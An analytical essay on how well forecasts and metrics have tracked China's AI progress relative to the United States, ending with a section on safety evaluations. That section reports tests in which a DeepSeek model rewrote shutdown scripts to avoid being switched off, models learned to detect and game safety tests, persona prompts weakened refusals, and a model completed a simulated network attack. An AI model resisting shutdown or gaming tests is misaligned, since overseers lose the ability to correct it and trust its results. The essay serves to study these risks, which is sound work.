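China's 2017 AI plan aimed to match the leading countries by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference in Washington that the plan was for China to catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate by 2030. Funding data made these goals look plausible. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%.

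Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, was more sceptical. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) combined measures of chips, data, research and commercial activity into an index on which the United States scored 33 and China 17. A year later, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States projected trends in highly cited papers forward.

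The defence assessment in the sample comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created to advise on security and defence. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could take the lead within a decade if trends didn't change. The last two forecasts date from 2024. In May, Schmidt put the United States two or three years ahead. In August, ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* concluded that China would catch up sooner or later.

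| Forecast | Main signals | Prediction | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese plan, as summarised by Schmidt, 2017 | State plans | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | Strong in face recognition by 2020, behind in language models in 2022, and still months behind overall |
| Ding, 2018 | Chips, data, research, companies and funding | China has about half of America's AI potential | ChatGPT supported the ranking, but no test can check the ratio |
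| Cady and Etzioni, 2019 | Citations | China ahead in the top 10% of papers by 2020 and the top 1% by 2025 | China ahead in total citations, but the US led 46 to 41 among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 |
| US security commission, 2021 | State plans, talent, research and investment | China could lead within a decade | Not due until 2031 |
| Schmidt, 2024 | Mainly access to chips | US two or three years ahead | DeepSeek's R1 reached the frontier eight months later |
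| ITIF, 2024 | Papers, patents, talent, investment and model tests | China will catch up, and may overtake | Gap very small in January 2025, then wider again |

These six forecasts were selected from well-known ones, and people remember the bold predictions, so the sample can't show how often forecasters are right. The six aren't independent either, because Schmidt also chaired the security commission.

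Two of the forecasts are almost impossible to prove wrong. ITIF gave no date, and the commission's forecast depended on a condition that no longer held after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and private investment in American AI soared. Cady and Etzioni made the most useful prediction because anyone could later check it by counting the same kind of paper. The table can't verify it exactly, since the top 100 is a much smaller group than the top 1%, but the prediction was clearly right about the direction. But a correct forecast of citations was little help in predicting which country would build the best chatbot.

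Even people with better access to information overestimated Chinese AI. Carnegie reports that between 2020 and 2022, many in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. They could point to China's dominance of the world face recognition market, its lead in the number of AI papers published, and chips designed by Alibaba and Baidu. These achievements were real, but none measured progress on large language models, where ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China was behind.

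China's funding share would have been equally misleading. By 2025, private AI investment was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, whereas extending the jump in China's share from 11% to 48% would have led to a forecast that China would dominate AI investment within a few years.

### The supercomputers that left the list

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Operators enter voluntarily by running a standard calculation called Linpack and sending in the result.

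The number of Chinese entries on the TOP500 list of supercomputers overstated China's strength in 2019 and greatly understated it by 2026. In 2019 China had more than 200 of the 500 entries, but many were ordinary server clusters at internet and telecoms companies. In November 2026 it had the fastest machine but only 18 entries, the seventh most of any country. The United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

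TOP500 reported in 2018 that Yang Meihong, director of the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, expected an exascale system, one that performs a billion billion calculations per second, by the first half of 2021. No Chinese exascale system appeared on the TOP500 list that year. In October 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform, citing an unnamed source, reported that China had secretly run the Linpack benchmark on two such systems in March. Data Center Dynamics put their sustained speed at around 1.05 exaflops, more than twice that of the Japanese machine then ranked first.

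Outsiders found several kinds of support for this report:

- **A specialist's briefing.** David Kahaner, who runs a programme that tracks Asian technology, described the machines at a conference in November 2021. Data Center Dynamics noted that some of the details matched peer-reviewed papers.
- **A scientific prize.** Chinese teams entered work done on two of the machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*.
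- **Published research.** An expert quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* said that papers about the science done on the machines gave a general idea of their design and capabilities.

This is strong evidence that the machines existed but weaker evidence of how fast they were. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark, had received no results for them and told the South China Morning Post that their performance "remains a mystery" (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

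Fear of American sanctions is the usual explanation for the secrecy, and analysts suggested it in *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), a Voice of America report. The dates are consistent with this explanation. In April 2021, a month after the reported tests and before the next list, the United States sanctioned Phytium and Sunway, whose chips the two machines used. Phytium then lost access to its manufacturer, TSMC. Appearing on the list would have drawn attention to the chips and to whoever was still making them.

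*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* adds another possible motive. Frontier, an American machine, was due soon and looked likely to be slightly faster. By leaking the news without publishing results, China could claim to be first and avoid a comparison it would probably lose.

According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Chinese operators then submitted nothing for three years, until LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, entered the June 2026 ranking in first place. It ran at 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% faster than the next machine. Both explanations fit its entry, because its chips are of Chinese design and it was sure to rank first. LineShine shows that China can now build an exascale computer, but it can't confirm the speeds from 2021, because it is a different machine with different chips.

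The ranking was never a good measure of AI. Its benchmark, Linpack, uses very precise numbers, while AI developers train their models with less precise ones, usually on graphics chips. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), experts said that LineShine may reveal more about China's wish to be self-sufficient than about its position in AI. A forecaster who took China's absence from the list as a sign of weakness in AI would have misjudged both China's supercomputers and what such machines are for.

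### What specialists knew about DeepSeek

DeepSeek was missing from the databases that track funding rounds. According to The Information, it relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until mid-2026.

Information about DeepSeek was public before it released R1, though. Chinese business media reported in 2023 that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the American export controls. DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war in China in May 2024, and the company published V3 with a detailed technical report that December, about four weeks before R1.

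ITIF's 2024 assessment overlooked DeepSeek even though it included evidence of the company's strength. It describes five start-ups as the heart of Chinese generative AI: Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI. All five were worth more than $1 billion, and most had links to Tsinghua University. DeepSeek appears as a newcomer to the June 2024 ranking of language models on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test, where it did at least as well as any of the five.

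| Developer | Best score, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 81 |
| Alibaba | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 76 |
| Zhipu | 76 |
| Baichuan | 72 |
| Moonshot | 72 |
| MiniMax | 71 |
| 01.AI | 63 |

The test covered only Chinese, and a gap of a few points could easily be noise, so nobody could have predicted R1 from this table. But the table was reason enough to add DeepSeek to a list of companies to watch. The model scores pointed to DeepSeek seven months early, while valuations and university connections pointed to other companies.

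DeepSeek received state money in 2026, but the first reports exaggerated its role. In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, with the chip industry's Big Fund reportedly leading the round. The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, of which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly supplied $3 billion and Tencent about $1.5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total. According to TechCentral.ie, the fund had originally intended to invest far more.

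Sun (2026) reports that most outside investors joined through a partnership without voting rights. The national fund could invest directly, got a vote and, unlike the others, did not have to hold its shares for a fixed period. Its 2% share of the money would therefore understate the state's influence.

By November DeepSeek had completed a second funding round. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the state-owned operator China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, whose largest shareholder is a state conglomerate, each supplied about 7.7% of the money. If the round raised the reported 105.5 billion yuan, the two together invested about 16 billion, or 16 times what the national fund invested in June. State-owned companies are not guidance funds, so a list of guidance-fund investments would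 omit this money.

In July 2026, Chen described the state as a common investor behind DeepSeek and other leading technology companies. That is now accurate, but state investment can't explain R1, which DeepSeek released 17 months before receiving its first state investment.

These rounds will also distort the next set of investment figures. They raised about $23 billion in total, nearly twice the $12.4 billion recorded for all private AI investment in China in 2025. If a database counts them, Chinese investment will seem to surge in 2026, partly because a company that had been training advanced models for years has started to raise money publicly.

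### Does invention matter less than use?

In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding has since argued that most assessments of China measure its ability to invent technology rather than its ability to spread it through the economy. Counts of patents, papers and leading companies measure only invention, so they overstate the long-run economic power of a country that is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

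Ding offers two historical examples. In the late nineteenth century the United States lagged behind Europe in advanced science but adopted new machinery very widely, and it became the largest industrial economy. The Soviet Union produced impressive science after the Second World War, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods. Ding finds that China today ranks much lower on measures of adoption, such as businesses' use of information technology, than on measures of invention.

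DeepSeek's success doesn't refute the diffusion-deficit argument, which concerns a whole economy rather than its best laboratory. A country could have the world's best model but few companies that know how to use it. For the same reason, a diffusion deficit can't be used to judge how capable or dangerous a country's best model is.

A stronger objection is that AI may spread differently from earlier technology. A factory needs new equipment and trained staff to automate a production line, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. That count doesn't measure productivity gains, and Ding would probably reply that those depend on engineers who can fit the technology to ordinary businesses.

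### When adoption becomes a target

Before August 2025, adoption figures looked like a good check on invention counts, partly because few people had a reason to inflate them. That month, the State Council's "AI+" plan gave more people a reason by calling for "new-generation intelligent terminals and agents" to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, expected the government to follow with more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents.

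The target would be easy to meet without much change in behaviour. An "intelligent terminal" can be a phone, and people replace their phones every few years anyway. If most new phones come with an AI assistant, the penetration rate will rise even if their owners never open it.

Counting organisations can also overstate adoption. Suppose a city asks its 20 hospitals to adopt AI, and each installs a free model that 5% of its staff use every week. Adoption is 100% measured by hospitals and 5% measured by staff, and it might be close to zero measured by decisions the model improved.

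This is still a prediction, because no study has yet compared Chinese adoption figures from before and after the target, as researchers have done with patents. A good test would compare the official adoption rate with something the plan doesn't reward, such as what businesses spend on AI services from their own budgets. If the official rate rose far faster than that spending in provinces with the strictest targets, inflated reporting would be the likely reason. Falling prices could hold down spending even as use grew, so researchers would also need to track how much the businesses used the services.

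### An error with no subsidy behind it

Outsiders also misjudge companies that receive no money from guidance funds. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much computing power the company uses to train its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. McCandlish added that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

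The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject, since it wants regulators to lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁵. But a lower threshold would bring more of its own models under the rules, which makes the disclosure more believable.

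The error here differs from the one in Chinese patent counts. China's patent office accurately counts the patents it has granted, but the count is a misleading measure of invention because rewards changed what people filed. Better data on the number of patents would not fix this. With Claude, outsiders' guesses didn't change how Anthropic trained its models. They were wrong because the data were missing, and publishing the data corrects them.

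Forecasters can distinguish the effects of subsidies from ordinary secrecy by comparing errors. If subsidies are the cause, the error should be larger for rewarded numbers than for similar unrewarded ones, and it should change when the reward does. Ordinary secrecy doesn't produce this pattern, and it affects countries with and without subsidies. By this test, DeepSeek's absence from investment data was an ordinary gap in the records. The supercomputers were missing because of policy, but probably because of American sanctions rather than Chinese subsidies.

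The disclosure also matters for forecasts about China, many of which assume that a chip shortage will hold Chinese developers back. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 30,000 Nvidia H800 chips, the type DeepSeek used for V3, could perform 10²⁶ calculations in a little over three months. A frontier model may therefore need fewer chips than forecasters assumed. But it also needs efficient methods, which Chinese developers may not have, and many more chips for experiments and for generating training data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

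Kaplan's article also shows how far public tests can lag behind a company's best model. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an unreleased model from September 2026 scored 181.8, while the best model the company had released by November scored 179.4. Even a forecaster who had seen every public test would have been at least two months out of date on Anthropic's capabilities.

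### Correcting a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know how far the best Chinese model will be behind the best American one at the end of 2027 first needs a more specific question than "Who will be winning?", so that somebody can later check the answer. A better question is how many months earlier an American developer had released a model as good as the best Chinese model released by 31 December 2027.

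Forecasters should discount counts that the state rewards. China's 6 to 1 lead in AI patents is weak evidence that it is ahead in AI, because the lead is much smaller per person and the two countries are roughly level in citations to AI papers after correcting for home bias. The corrected figures suggest two large and comparable research communities. They don't show how many months apart the countries are, so forecasters should use them only to rule out a very large gap.

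Adding state money cuts the 23-to-1 American lead in private investment to roughly 9 to 1, or 13 to 1 after allowing for overlap between the two totals. Private investors who copy a state fund add little new information, so their investments should not count as separate evidence. The remaining funding gap is large, but it coincided with a gap of only months between the best models, so it deserves little weight as evidence of capability.

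Forecasters can also double count tests. Two results from the same tester may share the same bias, so forecasters should average each tester's results before combining them with those of other testers.

| Tester or index | Chinese lag in 2026 results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 8 and 6 months | 7.0 months |
| UK AISI (hacking only) | 4–7 and 4 months | 4.8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 and 4.4–5.3 months | 4.4 months |
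| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 1.4 months |

Direct tests are preferable, especially private ones. The four averages have a mean of 4.4 months, which is probably too low because public benchmarks have understated the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. CAISI, whose evaluation includes an unpublished test, found the longest lag. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for 2026, and also for the end of 2027, since there is no good evidence that the gap is steadily growing or shrinking.

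Forecasts of China's lag should allow for a wider range than the four averages, which run from one to seven months but describe a single year. Since 2023 the lag on the Epoch index has been as long as 14 months. The pace of the frontier can also change. Epoch AI found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. New chip restrictions or a loss of access to American models could lengthen the lag, while another surprise like R1 could nearly close it.

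An 80% range of one to 14 months would allow for this. It leaves a 10% chance that China will be ahead or less than a month behind, and a 10% chance that it will be more than 14 months behind. These probabilities are based on judgement. Schmidt's 2024 estimate that China was two or three years behind would have been well outside the range, as would any claim that China's patent lead made it the leader in AI.

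The range would have to be even wider if it covered the best models developers have built, including unreleased ones. American laboratories are known to hold back stronger models, and there is much less public evidence about what Chinese laboratories hold back.

The forecaster should then update the estimate when new tests appear and ignore most other news. If a private test in 2027 showed the best Chinese model ten months behind, the central estimate should rise. Announcing another 100-billion-yuan fund should not change it, at least until the fund has paid for a model that somebody can test.

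## What the distortions mean for safety assessment

Safety assessors need to know the most harmful thing that the most capable system could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whereas an economist estimating how much AI will add to a country's output needs to know what ordinary companies can do with ordinary systems. National totals of money, patents and models are a poor guide to the worst case, even when they are accurate.

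### The best system, not the average one

Suppose ten laboratories in a country would each score 40 on a new test of hacking ability, but publish scores of 60 from a test whose questions they had practised. An eleventh laboratory would score 80 on the new test but is not on any list. An analyst who relies on the published scores would put both the average and the maximum at 60, when the true average is about 44 and the true maximum is 80.

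Discounting the published scores for inflation would make the second error worse. An analyst who correctly put the ten laboratories at 40 would understand the industry better, but would underestimate the system that matters most for safety by 40 points. Before January 2025, DeepSeek was in a similar position to the eleventh laboratory, at least in the investment databases.

An average can also mislead about a single model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI put the cost of one such attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so 22 attempts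 at that price would cost about $1,000.

One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the success rate precisely. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would probably give an attacker fewer chances.

Testers who want to find the most a model can do give it several attempts and remove obstacles. UK AISI allows five attempts at each of its shorter hacking tasks. CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block requests. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tracks 15 developers worldwide for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks and follows the highest risk score reached so far.

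### What each error costs

People who overestimate a rival may race against it. Around 1960, many American politicians and officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, which helped justify a large American build-up. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was well ahead.

A smaller example of the same kind of error comes from AI. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described excitement that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. On the browser-attack test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. An American official who believed GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were equally capable would have had less reason to support a delay for safety testing, because any delay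 would seem to give China the lead.

It is hard to show that such beliefs have reduced safety work, because competition for customers among AI companies could have the same effect. There is better evidence that confusion does harm. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and disagreement over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks.

UK AISI gives a reason not to underestimate the followers. It treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses, before anyone can download a model that is as good at finding them. That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by June 2026. A hospital that had planned around the older figure would have had two or three months less to prepare than it expected.

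Agreements between governments also take time to negotiate. A government that thinks a rival is years behind will see little reason to start talks about dangerous systems, and both sides may then have such systems before they have agreed on any rules.

Which error is more harmful depends on the decision. Suppose hospitals need six months to secure their networks. If analysts expect a dangerous open model in ten months and it arrives in four, the hospitals are exposed for two months. If analysts expect it in four months and it arrives in ten, the hospitals spend more than they needed to, but they are safe.

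Suppose an American company is considering a three-month delay to test a risky model, and its nearest Chinese rival is six months behind. If the company thinks the rival is only one month behind, it may skip the tests. Overestimating the rival causes the harm in this case, so a deliberately high estimate of Chinese capability is not cautious for every purpose. Testers can serve both decisions better by publishing a range of estimates.

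### A 90% pass mark

Some AI safety metrics are targets too. The main Chinese example is a standard for chatbots and similar services from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The current version, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and requires at least 90% of the content sampled from a model to be free of 31 types of risk.

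According to Tech Jack Solutions, assessors use 1,000 questions for this test and another 300 that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of those. If the 1,000 questions covered the 31 types evenly and only the overall rate counted, a model could fail every question on three types, about 97 in total, and still pass. A pass mark of this kind measures how often answers are acceptable, not how bad the worst answer is or how well the model could hack a network.

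The standard suggests that companies keep a bank of test questions, use it to improve the model, and then retest the model. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but it makes the pass rate a weaker guide to how the model will answer new questions. The rules on refusal are harder to exploit. A model must refuse plainly extreme questions and answer all others, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

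*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most came from a set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave acceptable answers 98.3% of the time, slightly more often than Alibaba's Qwen3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.2%, slightly below a small and much weaker DeepSeek model. The pass rate is therefore nearly useless as a sign of capability.

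A model's result on one safety test is also a poor guide to how well it resists misuse in other areas. Cui and colleagues repeated some questions after telling the models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse. Acceptable answers fell from 97% to 91% for Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for foreign ones, so the Chinese models looked much harder to manipulate. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, although less often than other Chinese models. Developers seem to put the most work into the safeguards that their own governments and customers care about.

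Language may matter for the same reason. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found that it was easier to get dangerous information from several Chinese models in English than in Chinese. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Both results would make sense if developers had mainly prepared for Chinese-language tests. The first could also have a simpler cause, such as people having developed more ways to trick models in English.

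### Registered models and safety papers

Cui and colleagues report that companies had registered 663 language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, by December 2025. Companies register a model before offering it to the public, so the total measures how many services have sought permission. It excludes models that companies use only internally or haven't released, and it may count one underlying model several times if different companies build services on it.

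Registration can also help a company win customers. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, advises government offices to choose only registered models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. A company that wants such contracts has a reason to register even a model nearly identical to others. The guidelines also warn offices against "digital formalism", including redundant projects and forced use of AI, so the government is aware that officials may adopt AI mainly for show.

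Leading Chinese AI companies publish safety results for few of the models they release. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine of these companies and found safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

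The low share is a concern, but it doesn't show how many of the most dangerous models lack results. The 857 models date back to 2021, and many were probably too weak to pose much risk. If the share became a target, a company could raise it by running one short test on every minor version while publishing nothing about its best model.

Counts of research papers have a similar weakness. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, the AI Index counted these papers on responsible AI at selected conferences:

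| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 322 | 812 | +152% |
| United States | 788 | 394 | −50% |

The United States still has more papers in total for 2019 to 2025. Research communities rarely change this much in a year, so some of the swing may come from which conferences the index covered or how it classified papers. The combined total for the two countries rose by only 9%.

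Responsible AI is also a broad subject that includes bias, interpretability and governance, so a paper on unfair loan decisions counts as much as one on preventing a model from helping with a biological weapon. The paper count doesn't show whether any developer used the research, and it omits safety work that companies don't publish. China's 812 papers are evidence of growing academic interest, but they don't show that Chinese models are safer than American ones.

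### What tests of dangerous abilities found

Direct tests are more useful. One of the broadest is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compares a newer version of V4 Pro with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. The table shows the assessment's main results on hacking and safeguards alongside those of the British and American institutes.

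| Model | Tester | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts | Did not prevent it from attempting attacks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | Can help find and exploit flaws, but can't complete an attack on a live target alone | Safety scores fell by 40–65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods |

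Concordia AI found that the new DeepSeek model was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas, but much safer than its predecessor. A less capable model can still be riskier if it is easier to misuse. Guardrails added around the model recovered 18 to 47 of the points it lost under attack, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails.

The evidence is thinner on biology than on hacking. The DeepSeek model beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thinks it could help users solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA sequences. That is far from showing that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right.

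Chinese institutions also test for these risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory that cover hacking, persuasion, deception and AI systems that do AI research. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

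The loss-of-control results are the hardest to interpret. In Concordia AI's tests, the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% with guardrails. But the model often showed signs of detecting the test. The true rate could be higher if detecting the test made it behave better, or lower if it treated the shutdown as fiction.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports findings from the company Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could do it.

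A high score in hacking may lead to restrictions, unlike a high score in mathematics, which attracts customers. A developer that fears restrictions has a reason to test its model with few attempts or with all its safeguards on, and the published score would then understate what the model can do.

### What open weights reveal, and what stays out of reach

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or its safeguards, but CAISI could measure both because the weights were public. Outsiders can also retest an old model when better methods appear, or train it further to see what a skilled attacker could do with it.

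Even government testers don't always test models with their built-in refusals removed. CAISI did not do so for GLM-5.2, although it notes that people can remove them. Its results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, and a skilled attacker could probably do more.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to check but impossible to recall. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or add a filter to every copy. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, though neither completed the hardest simulated network. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

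The result also suggests that Moonshot may have a more dangerous version that outsiders can't test. The reduction may have been small, or the original may have been well ahead of Mythos 5, and tests of the published model can't show which. Reducing a dangerous ability is good for safety if it works, but it may make the best public model a worse guide to the best private one.

Military systems are harder to assess. The Chinese military can download the same open models as everyone else, so tests of those models show the minimum capability available to it. They can't show what the military has added, such as secret data on weaknesses in foreign networks. That minimum would also become less informative if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Z.ai has already used a staged release for GLM-5.3, although Concordia AI's newsletter concluded in October 2026 that new Chinese export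 controls on AI would not end open-weight releases.

### Can the remedies be corrupted?

Private tests of downloaded models are probably the hardest remedy to corrupt, because the developer controls neither the questions nor the conditions. But they can't cover closed or unreleased systems, and the other remedies depend more on what companies choose to reveal.

Shared test protocols would let governments compare results without arguing over methods. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is a small example, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its topics. If a government paid companies for passing, however, they would train their models on the tasks they expected to see. Testers can make this harder by publishing the method and keeping the questions private,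 as the security company Gray Swan does with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

A protocol also has to specify the number of attempts. Gray Swan puts the chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% in one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 69%. A company could truthfully publish only the 5.7% figure and leave readers thinking the safeguards are much stronger than they are.

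Outside evaluators can examine closed models if the developer gives them access. DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. These terms remove the most direct pressure on the evaluator, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and could choose a different one next time. Concordia AI also tested the model only through its online interface. Subsidizing each evaluation would make matters worse by rewarding companies for commissioning many cheap reports. A common fund that assigned evaluators at random would be harder to exploit.

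Rankings of companies' openness are a weak substitute for evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than other Chinese developers. That can be true even though Z.ai published nothing on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, because the other developers may publish even less.

If developers disclosed how much computing power they use, outsiders could more easily identify which of them might have a very capable model. But a Chinese company may give one figure to a city that subsidises data centres and a lower one to American officials who control chip exports. A legal threshold would create another distortion. If stricter rules began at 10²⁵ calculations, a company could report slightly less by leaving out the computing power it used to generate training data, much as manufacturers relabelled expenses to qualify for a tax cut. Inspectors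 could check the reports against chip purchases and electricity bills, but more efficient training would still make dangerous models possible below the threshold.

Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests missed, but only after something has gone wrong. The number of reports is a poor target, whether the aim is to raise it or lower it. If one company monitors its model closely and reports 40 incidents in a year, while another barely monitors its model and reports two, punishing companies for each reported incident would favour the second. Paying for each report would encourage trivial ones. Regulators would learn more by investigating the serious cases and protecting the people who report them. Even a company that reported everything it saw would miss most misuse of an open-weight model, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.
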